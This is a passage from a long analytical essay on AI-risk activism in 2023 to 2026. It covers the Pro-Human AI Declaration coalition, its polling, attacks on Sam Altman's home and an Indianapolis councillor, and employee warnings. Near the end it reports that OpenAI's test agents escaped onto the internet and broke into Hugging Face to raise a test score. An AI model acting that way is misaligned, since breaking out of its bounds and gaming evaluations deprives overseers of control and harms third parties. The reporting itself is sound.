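That is encouraging for anyone who hopes evidence will settle the argument. But the study compares optimists with pessimists, and an ethicist who considers superintelligence a fantasy may be optimistic about extinction risk and pessimistic about AI's other effects. Gebru could change her forecast if AI systems became obviously more dangerous, without needing to change her view that migrants and gig workers should have a say in what companies build.

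### From "The Social Dilemma" to "The A.I. Dilemma"

The Center for Humane Technology began with present harms and later took up catastrophic ones. Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, founded it in 2018 with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll. Harris and Raskin became widely known through "The Social Dilemma", a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former employees of technology companies explained how social media software picks whatever is likely to hold each user's attention. The film blamed this software for addiction, teenage depression and political division.

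On 9 March 2023, five days before the release of GPT-4, Harris and Raskin gave a talk in San Francisco called "The A.I. Dilemma". They described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and language models as the second, and applied their argument about competition in social media to AI. A social media company that declined to exploit its users' weaknesses would lose them to one that did, so even well-meaning executives ended up in a race. Likewise, they said, an AI company that took its time over safety would fall behind one that released its model at once. The reasoning resembles Jacques Ellul's, but Harris and Raskin did not give up on choice as he did. They concluded that companies needed common rules, and wanted companies to slow the public release of new models. Both signed the pause letter later that month.

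The argument about competition is sound, and it explains why Altman or Amodei might sincerely fear extinction and keep building, but it is a different argument from the one about loss of control. Social media software mostly did what its owners wanted, which was to hold people's attention. The closest parallel to loss of control is that a system pursuing a crude goal very effectively can do damage that nobody intended. Even the evidence that social media did such damage is weaker than the film implied. In a study published in *Science* in July 2023, researchers working with Meta replaced the usual feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes were no less polarised.

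Harris and Raskin were also careless with their most frightening number. They told the audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because people fail to control AI. The number came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. Fewer than 200 people answered that question, which covered severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Most of the talk was about more immediate dangers, such as cloned voices, automated blackmail and chatbots that befriend children. Raskin had tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old girl, and the chatbot advised the supposed girl on how to make her first sexual experience, with a 31-year-old man, special. The centre kept working on such cases, and in 2024 it advised lawyers for Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself.

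## The Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, which went much further than its 2023 request for a six-month pause. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed it. In March 2026 the institute and dozens of unions, religious bodies and campaign groups published a longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for the same ban and adds clauses on family life, monopolies and legal liability. Its supporters include both technology enthusiasts and people who call themselves near-Luddites.

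### From a pause to a prohibition

The core of *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is one sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. A paragraph of context first says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists dangers ranging from people becoming economically useless to human extinction.

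The 2023 letter at least named a model, GPT-4, that companies could compare their systems with. The new statement sets no such threshold, so a company could keep training larger systems and claim each time that the result would fall short of superintelligence.

The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and the former Irish president Mary Robinson among the first signatories. Press coverage emphasized Prince Harry. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named him before Hinton, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) named him alongside Bannon and the rapper will.i.am. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI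 Safety Newsletter 65*.

### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

The institute then tried to turn a list of signatures into a movement. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026, and that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, union officials, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and broadcasters who supported Trump. Participants told Nguyen that Max Tegmark had invited them. Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute's event page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates it to 26 to 28 January.

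The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. It had included the industry in its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the 23 principles that came out of it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that companies' size and money tend to make their view dominate such events. Leaving them out probably made the text franker, but it also meant that few attendees had a reason to ask about a clause's drawbacks. That may be why even the least popular position won the approval of 94 per cent of those attending.

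An NBC News report, *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, says that several organisations had drafted the text at earlier meetings convened by the institute. The institute wrote the preamble. The event page says the signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so each can still object to the wording.

### The 33 clauses

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, the same number given in the institute's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34, probably because the draft on the event page lists a clause called "Capability Honesty" twice.

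The declaration has five parts, on human control, concentrated power, "the human experience", liberty, and corporate accountability. Grouping the clauses by the tradition they come from divides them differently, although several could fit under more than one tradition.

| Tradition | Clauses | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocacy | 8 | Human control (two clauses), the ban on superintelligence, off-switches, a ban on "reckless" designs, review before development, independent safety standards, keeping humanity's options open |
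| Technology criticism | 8 | Family and community bonds, children's emotional attachment to AI, children's growth, addiction, enfeeblement, no legal personhood for AI, democratic authority over major changes, AI that solves real problems |
| Labour, consumer and civil-liberties politics | 17 | Monopolies, shared prosperity, bailouts, honest claims about products, testing of chatbots, labels, disclosure that an AI is an AI, trustworthiness, free speech and worship, personal data, emotional data, liability (three clauses), companies' influence over rules, explaining failures, professional duties |

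An AI safety organisation convened the coalition, but only about a quarter of the declaration's clauses come from AI safety, and the word "extinction" does not appear. The ban on superintelligence also became slightly weaker. In October, lifting it required a consensus that superintelligence *will* be safe, while the declaration requires a consensus only that it *can* be, which doesn't mean that a particular developer will make it safe.

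The clause on reckless designs would stop companies from designing AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A company can choose not to connect a model to missiles, but hardly anyone would design a model to resist shutdown on purpose. According to the loss-of-control argument, that resistance would come from training that nobody fully understands, so a rule about designers' choices could easily fail to prevent it. Independent review before development, which another clause requires, has a better chance of catching it.

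### Whether a tool differs from a replacement

The preamble contrasts a "race to replace" people with "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that add to what people can do. Tegmark similarly told reporters that AI had "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish". However, a tool that helps one person often replaces someone else.

Suppose an agency employs 30 translators who each produce ten pages a day. A program that drafts translations lets each of them produce 30. If customers still want 300 pages a day, the agency needs only ten translators, and the program has replaced the other 20. If lower prices bring in orders for 900 pages, all 30 keep their jobs. Whether the program is a tool or a replacement depends on the demand for translation, what the employer decides and what a union can negotiate, so nobody could tell which it is by inspecting the program.

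The declaration's preamble warns that AI will replace people in most jobs, but none of its 33 clauses limits layoffs. The closest clause, on democratic authority, says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. It does not specify whether that means a law, a referendum or a vote by the workforce.

The line is easier to draw for children's chatbots. A company can decide whether a homework tutor tells a child that it missed her, or messages her at bedtime to keep her talking. The declaration's clauses on emotional attachment, addiction and claiming experiences an AI lacks would ban those features but still allow the tutoring. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using Character.AI, endorsed the declaration.

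Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, proposed a more precise test for superintelligence in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human". He argued that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that people can control a system that lacks one of the three. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, is neither general nor autonomous. But the same general model can answer questions in one product and work unsupervised for hours in another. Its autonomy depends partly on how customers use it, and companies have a strong commercial reason to offer more autonomy.

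An off-switch is also useless to people who depend too heavily on a machine to turn it off, as Kaczynski warned. The declaration's main safeguards against such dependence are the clause against enfeebling users and the demand that humans keep the "capacity" to override AI systems. Neither includes a way to measure how dependent people have become.

### Religious and conservative opposition to transhumanism

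The preamble also says that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". This reflects an objection almost absent from earlier open letters on AI. Many Christians believe that God made human beings in his image, and some conclude that people have no right to redesign themselves. On this view, it would be wrong to use even a perfectly obedient AI to merge people with machines. Hardin quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

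Joe Allen has spent years making this case to conservative audiences. He covered AI and transhumanism for about five years on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, according to Spitfire News. *The cyborg future is coming*, published by The Blaze, the media company founded by broadcaster Glenn Beck, reports on Allen's discussion of the subject on another podcast. He has also argued with transhumanists directly. Humanity Plus' *Philosophy* (2023) advertises an online debate between him and a panel that included Max More.

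These programmes gave safety advocates access to people who would never read LessWrong. Allen interviewed Nate Soares of MIRI about extinction for *War Room*. Allen later left to help start Humans First, a group that campaigns against the AI companies' power, and returned to the programme to promote its town-hall meetings in Florida. Bannon's listeners heard about the danger from someone they already trusted, but as part of a larger story about godless billionaires that a safety researcher might not recognise.

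London Futurists and its chair, David Wood, also endorsed the declaration. Wood is a transhumanist who looks forward, in his book *The Abolition of Aging* (2016), to medicine that would let people stay young indefinitely, so the sentence about altering humanity seems to describe him. He could still sign without contradicting himself, because that sentence is in the preamble and no clause forbids altering people.

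Nick Bostrom and Toscano may both be able to accept the declaration's clause that AI development must not "severely limit humanity's future options", because it doesn't mention any particular option. The clause is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, and he counted a failure to become posthuman among the disasters. Toscano could accept it in the belief that transhumanism would limit humanity.

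### What the signatories gave up

NBC counted more than 40 organisations at the launch. Anyone could ask to join later, and the list now includes a travel agent and a twelve-year-old boy. The most politically important signatories are those who can mobilise others, such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The list is slightly less impressive than some coverage suggested. Nguyen had to correct a statement that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had signed, when only its Tech Institute had.

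Each group accepted gaps in order to sign.

- Safety advocates got the ban on superintelligence without any mention of a treaty or of limits on computing power. PauseAI endorsed the declaration, although it wants to stop companies from training more powerful models now and the declaration would let them continue.
- Unions got a promise of shared prosperity, but no protection for jobs and no payment for training data. The clause on personal data might cover an actor's face, but it would not cover a screenwriter's script.
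- Religious conservatives got family, faith and a refusal of legal personhood for AI. Their objection to altering human beings got one sentence in the preamble.
- Progressives got clauses against monopolies and bailouts, but nothing on racial discrimination or the environmental cost of data centres. Sharing AI's benefits "broadly" could mean higher taxes, higher wages or just cheaper goods, so Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader can both support it.
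- Conservatives who distrust government accepted independent overseers with the power to prohibit AI systems.

Allen told Nguyen that people at the meeting had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. The final text mentions only weapons of mass destruction, so it does not clearly prohibit autonomous drones.

The signatories include two critics who have little patience with talk of superintelligence. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, argued in 2023 that the corporations controlling AI were a bigger danger than conscious machines. The same year, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier described AI as a new form of collaboration between people in his *New Yorker* essay "There Is No A.I." Neither had to change position to endorse a text that is mostly about what companies may do. But they also endorsed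 its ban on superintelligence, so opponents of the ban can't claim that only believers in the technology support it.

The ethicists who had attacked the 2023 letter, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, did not sign the declaration. It has no clause on discrimination, which would give them a good reason not to. Hinton, who signed the October statement, is missing too. The event page lists staff from the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Roosevelt Institute, but none of these organisations endorsed the declaration. They range from the political right to the left, so party politics is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

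Paul Kingsnorth is also absent, and someone who wants people to refuse AI would find it hard to endorse a promise of "unprecedented health and prosperity" from AI tools. Allen did endorse it, and he told NBC that the signatories ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "a few of us quasi-Luddites". Allen can treat the declaration as a first step, while Wood may think it goes as far as anyone should.

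### What the poll measured

The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely American voters through web panels on 19 and 20 February 2026, before publishing the declaration. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 per cent preferred a vision of AI with humans in charge, and 10 per cent preferred fast progress with light rules. Trump voters chose human control by 73 per cent to 14.

The wording made a lopsided result very likely. The first statement combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and holding companies responsible for harm. The second combined speed with few rules and left markets to decide what works. Respondents who wanted both new medicines quickly and protection for children from chatbots had to choose one statement. The first statement left out the drawbacks that opponents of regulation usually raise, such as slower cures or a Chinese lead in AI.

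Unlike the paired questions, the question on superintelligence gave respondents a single statement, that development should be prohibited until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Sixty-nine per cent agreed, 9 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent did neither. People answering surveys tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, especially on an unfamiliar subject, and here they had no opposing argument to consider. The statement against AI monopolies also received 69 per cent, but in a paired question, where 16 per cent chose the alternative.

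The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Weighting the answers to resemble the electorate reduced the poll's precision to that of a simple random sample of about 435 people.

Even so, neutral wording would probably not turn a 60-point lead into a majority for building superintelligence. The institute got a similar result in 2025. According to a comment under a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. But both polls came from the institute, which wants the ban, and agreeing with a ban in a survey is much easier than voting against a politician who opposes it.

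### Attacks from the right and the left

Dawn reports that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China win. The declaration's emphasis on useful tools partly answers the complaint about innovation, but not the one about China, since none of the clauses mentions other countries. A ban that applied only to American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue.

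Other critics focused on Humans First, which had endorsed the declaration. In March the group held a meeting in a Manhattan church hall for about 75 people, ranging from MAGA conservatives to environmentalists, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors.

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called the group a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to bring censorship to the right. He reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group, and that the center had received more than $12 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, shared the article in a post viewed more than 21 million times.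 Musk, who runs an AI company, called it "troubling".

Schachtel was right about the group's origins. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, confirmed to NBC that the center had incubated Humans First and lent it money, which the group planned to repay from donations. But that does not mean the group tricked its conservative members. Allen replied, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." Schachtel allowed that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine and complained that the organisers had "harvested" them, but most political coalitions form by finding people who already agree. His charge of censorship is weaker still, because the declaration includes a clause protecting free speech and has no provisions on political content.

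Spitfire News attacked the alliance from the left. Humans First supported a Florida bill, proposed by Republican governor Ron DeSantis, that would require a parent's consent before children could open accounts with companion chatbots. To enforce this, companies would probably have to check everyone's age, which could mean that adults must upload identity documents. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting had raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance. Spitfire News added that officials such as DeSantis would enforce any laws the coalition won, even if many progressives had helped pass them.

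This is also a serious objection to the declaration, because it calls for both child protection and privacy without ranking them. Allen dismissed the backlash against age checks. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, gave Nguyen a better defence of the alliance in general. She argued that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and some of the union's usual opponents made the same demand.

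### What the coalition did next

The institute's "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign had a budget of up to $8 million and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March the institute also announced that DeSantis had told Florida's agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI.

Humans First was only briefly bipartisan. In April it announced that it would work only with conservatives, under Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, and that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation. The Dossier reported the split approvingly. The two sides evidently found it harder to run an organisation together than to endorse a text. The split may also have been tactical, since a purely conservative group is harder for someone like Sacks to dismiss.

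The conservative half soon made a more specific demand than any in the declaration. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Kremer, signed a letter organised by Humans First, according to F-NEWS's *Bannons KI-Aufstand*. They asked the president to make companies submit their most powerful models for testing and government approval before release. This would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, though a model can also do damage inside the company before it is released.

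In July Humans First organised protests against data centres, again working with the left. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), which relies on a review by Fox News, reported that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of the protests and that few people came to several others. Humans First had named the chapter on its own website, though Townhall presented the Greens as evidence of a hidden network. People can oppose a data centre near their homes without agreeing on anything else.

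Aguirre helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations. Besides coordinating policy, it plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", a project that suits the declaration's techno-optimists much better than its quasi-Luddites. Bannon was still willing to appear with the left. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he and Sanders, who had not endorsed the declaration, would join the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon at an event for "pro-human" AI on 15 September.

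## Attacks on AI executives and officials, April 2026

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Four days later someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Neither attack injured anyone. Supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, then barely a month old, were trying to show that ordinary, law-abiding people opposed the AI companies. They now had to answer the charge that warnings of extinction encourage violence. The evidence links such warnings to the San Francisco attack but not to the Indianapolis one.

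### The shots in Indianapolis

Ron Gibson, a Democrat, represents a district on the near north and east sides of Indianapolis. On 1 April a city commission approved a data centre there for the developer Metrobloks, according to WRTV's *‘No Data Centers’* (2026). Gibson had backed the project. Gunfire woke him at about 12:45 a.m. the following Monday, and he found a note on his doorstep reading "No Data Centers". He said in a statement to Mirror Indy that the bullets had struck steps from the table where his eight-year-old son had been playing with Lego the day before. The boy was at home during the shooting.

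Police believed that the attack was isolated and targeted, and the FBI was helping them, according to 2 News' *Indianapolis-Councilman's Home*. Press coverage has named no suspect, so the note is the only public evidence of a motive. It makes anger about data centres by far the most likely motive. But people oppose data centres over noise, electricity bills, water use or distrust of the officials who approve them, and nothing in the note suggests that its writer feared superintelligence.

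The shooting has made local politics slightly less open. Gibson used to want his constituents to know where he lived, but he now supports a proposal to remove councillors' home addresses from their ethics forms and the city's website, though he admits that anyone can still find most of them online. The council's ethics committee backed the proposal four to one, according to WRTV's *Indianapolis councilors to vote on hiding their home addresses*. Frank Mascari, who voted against it, said councillors needed to be open with the people they represent.

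### The fire at Sam Altman's house

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he threw the petrol bomb early on 10 April, setting fire to a gate, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Officials had not said whether Altman was at home, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

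He faces state and federal charges. San Francisco's district attorney charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, as well as attempted arson and other offences. Those charges carry sentences ranging from 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) describes the firearm as a gun, but federal law also counts a petrol bomb as a firearm.

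The evidence of motive comes mainly from a document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, says that in the document he argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and admitted trying to kill Altman. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying he also wrote of "our impending extinction". Federal prosecutor Craig Missakian said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

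Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun having mental health problems.

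In July Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of ordinary prosecution), but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. A judge set the preliminary hearing, where the court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The allegations were still unproven.

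Psychosis and fear of AI could both have played a part. Psychosis might explain why he acted violently on a belief that others hold peacefully, and the belief might explain why he targeted an AI executive. The document alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed, but a trial may show this.

*Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reported that gunfire also struck Altman's house within days of the fire. Because the motive is unknown, the gunfire should not count as another attack on the AI industry.

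### Whether extinction warnings lead to violence

Fortune's headline called the suspect an "AI doomer", and the case seemed to confirm an old worry. Émile Torres, one of the critics behind the TESCREAL acronym, had warned in 2023 that people who believe AI is about to kill everyone might turn to violence. The reasoning is simple:

1. Safety advocates tell the public that AI companies may soon cause everyone's death.
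2. Most people think force can be justified to stop somebody who is about to kill.
3. Some of those who believe the warning will therefore think they are entitled to attack the companies.

Safety advocates reply that the conclusion also depends on the premise that an attack would prevent the deaths. Several companies in more than one country are trying to build superintelligence. If one chief executive died, his colleagues and competitors would continue, probably with better security and more public sympathy. Advocates also say that violence discredits their cause and is wrong in itself.

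Their practical argument is sound, but it may not persuade someone desperate enough to value even a short delay. The moral argument is stronger because it does not depend on guessing what an attack would achieve. A person who kills because of a forecast gives the victims no chance to dispute it, and confident forecasts of catastrophe can be wrong, as Kirkpatrick Sale's was.

The claim that violence discredits a cause has some support. Non-violent neo-Luddites, for example, had to spend their 1996 congress distancing themselves from Kaczynski. But in experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics by one group could increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Participants read about animal rights and climate campaigns, most of them invented, so a real attack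 on a family home could easily have a different effect, especially if the public can't tell the groups apart.

The anti-abortion movement offers a useful comparison for whether warnings about AI produce attackers. Many opponents of abortion sincerely believe that clinics kill children, and nearly all have campaigned peacefully, but anti-abortion extremists have murdered at least eleven people in the United States since 1993. This suggests that believing that mass killing is taking place very rarely leads to violence, but that a movement with millions of followers should expect a few violent ones. AI safety advocates are in a similar position, and they will reach more unstable people as their audience grows.

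That is a reason for them to speak carefully, but not to stop warning people. If the danger is real, the public needs to know about it, and if it is not, the warnings are wrong whether or not anyone acts on them violently. Some of the warnings also come from the companies' own leaders. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and after the attack he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist. Anyone who condemns the warnings because they might lead to violence would also have to condemn the words of some enthusiasts. Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and a reader who took that literally might feel entitled to attack people who want to slow AI down.

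How advocates describe the companies matters too. Someone can argue that a technology may kill everyone without calling its developers murderers, and a listener who hears only the first claim has less reason to attack a particular person. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centres is a harder case. His distinction between lawful force and individual violence is real, since most people think about police and armies that way. But a reader who has just read that preventing AI is worth some risk of nuclear war may pay little attention to that distinction.

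Altman posted a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy, and suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* that week might have influenced the attacker. Prosecutors have not said that it did, and the document they describe listed several executives and investors, which an article about Altman would not explain. A movement that wants companies to answer for their conduct depends on critical reporting about powerful people, so giving that up would be much harder than giving up a slogan.

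### Talk of AI as inevitable

In July, Combs (2026) reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that extremism researchers had pointed to a different kind of rhetoric. They think describing AI's adoption as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. On this view, the technology's promoters bear some of the responsibility because they tell people that AI will take their jobs and that nothing can stop it.

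The idea is plausible, because people who think they can influence a decision have a reason to keep using lawful methods. The Indianapolis shooting partly fits, since it came five days after the commission's vote. But many communities lose planning disputes without anyone opening fire, and nobody knows whether the shooter had ever attended a meeting or thought the decision was final. In San Francisco, the published evidence is about extinction rather than inevitability.

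Safety advocates can also make people desperate by saying that extinction is almost certain and no government will act. PauseAI is less bleak, because it tells supporters that an international pause is possible and gives them ways to work toward one. The ethicists who rejected the 2023 pause letter also deny that the AI race is inevitable. If the researchers are right, both groups may make violence less likely by insisting that people still have a choice.

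Tension over data centres continued after April. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. These problems differ, because a threat is meant to frighten an official into changing a decision, while a resident whom police remove from a meeting may only have spoken for too long.

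### What campaign groups can do about violence

After the San Francisco attack, the Future of Life Institute said that intimidation had "no place" in the debate, and PauseAI said the suspect had no formal ties to it, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026). PauseAI's denial does not rule out informal ties, such as reading its material or joining an online discussion. Such contact would not make the group responsible for a crime, but a membership rule has limited effect on people whose only ties are informal.

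PauseAI holds lawful protests and asks participants to stay peaceful. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, deliberately breaks the law but rules out violence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. Such civil disobedience inconveniences a company without hurting anyone, and the protesters can explain themselves in court. It also requires discipline, because the group has to make very clear which laws it is asking members to break.

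Stop AI had to enforce its rule against violence in November 2025. It announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had warned the police and AI companies' security staff. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The episode tested the group's commitment better than condemning a stranger's attack would, because Stop AI reported one of its own leaders before anyone at an AI company had been harmed.

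A code of conduct mainly works on people who want to stay in the group. Someone who acts alone can ignore it, so campaigners also need moderators who notice when a supporter starts talking about violence or seems to be losing touch with reality, and who know whom to call. Getting an ill person treated early may do more good than denouncing him after an attack.

### The comparison with the Luddites

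Commentators soon compared the attackers with the Luddites. An unsigned opinion article on the Greek news site Skai argues that the comparison fails because the Luddites had been shut out of politics. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made it illegal for workers to bargain together over wages, hours and conditions, and some turned to sabotage. Americans, by contrast, can go to legislatures, courts and government agencies, and state legislators have introduced more than 1,500 bills on AI.

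The contrast is broadly right, but the ban on bargaining explains less than the article suggests. The Nottinghamshire knitters negotiated with hosiers despite the law, and in 1812 they lobbied for a bill to regulate their trade, which the House of Lords rejected. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, yet six years later farm labourers were breaking threshing machines across southern England. A legal right to negotiate was evidently not enough to prevent machine-breaking, since the labourers could legally form unions but had little bargaining power, and almost none of them could vote.

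Americans may also doubt that the channels open to them work. In a Pew survey cited by Skai, 44 per cent trusted the authorities to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent had little or no trust in them. How much influence people have depends on what they oppose. They can speak at a planning hearing about a data centre and vote against councillors who approve it, as voters did in Festus, Missouri. They have no comparable hearing on whether a company may train a more powerful model, and Congress has never voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence. That is a good argument for creating a public process for these decisions, but it does not excuse attacking people while lawful campaigning is still possible.

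Bug's *Nova pobuna protiv strojeva*, a Croatian commentary, finds a closer resemblance between the Luddites' grievances and those of people who resent AI today. It sees the Luddites much as Brian Merchant does, and argues that people now resent AI because workers and local communities will pay for it while others collect the profits. It adds that this resentment does not legitimise violence. The comparison fits opponents of data centres fairly well, but not someone who attacks an executive to prevent human extinction, since fairer wages or cheaper electricity would not remove that fear.

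The methods also differ, since the Luddites mostly broke machines, whereas both attacks in April 2026 were on family homes. Nottinghamshire hosiers usually knew what they had to do to avoid attack, but neither Gibson nor Altman could have met the attackers' apparent demands alone. Gibson did not control the commission that had approved the data centre, and Altman does not control the other companies building advanced AI. The Luddites also attacked people at times, and their murder of the mill owner William Horsfall is the nearest parallel to what prosecutors allege in San Francisco. Three men were hanged for the murder, which did not save the croppers' trade.

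## Warnings from inside the AI companies, 2026

Some of the most widely read warnings about AI in 2026 came from people who were building it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for slower progress. They all worried about the speed of AI development without rejecting AI itself. Reporters and legislators took them seriously, but some technology critics thought the builders of a dangerous product were the wrong people to decide what to do about it.

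### A book and a break-in

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it they make the loss-of-control argument for general readers and call for an international ban on building superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and shares many of their fears, says the book convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and prepared him and others to react to the events of 2026.

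In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the agents were trying to raise their score on an internal test. Nobody had told them to break in, so the case looked like a small version of what the book describes, where an ordinary goal leads a capable system to do harm. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* reports that on 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in. The insiders who spoke up that summer could therefore cite a real event, which Bill Joy could not do in 2000.

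### What the employees asked for

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", opens by saying that AI could "help create a dramatically better future". Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
2. AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it.
3. Society may need to buy time to deal with the risks.
4. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on.
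5. Nobody yet has the technical or legal tools to slow everyone down together.

The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They gave no examples, but the tools might include ways to check whether a foreign data centre is secretly training a more powerful model. Fortune correctly described the letter as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although CNN reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development.

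People who want very different things supported this modest request. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes one OpenAI employee who opposes stopping and looks forward to a galaxy with many superintelligences. Another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban. As with the one-sentence statement of 2023, executives could express concern by signing without interrupting any work.

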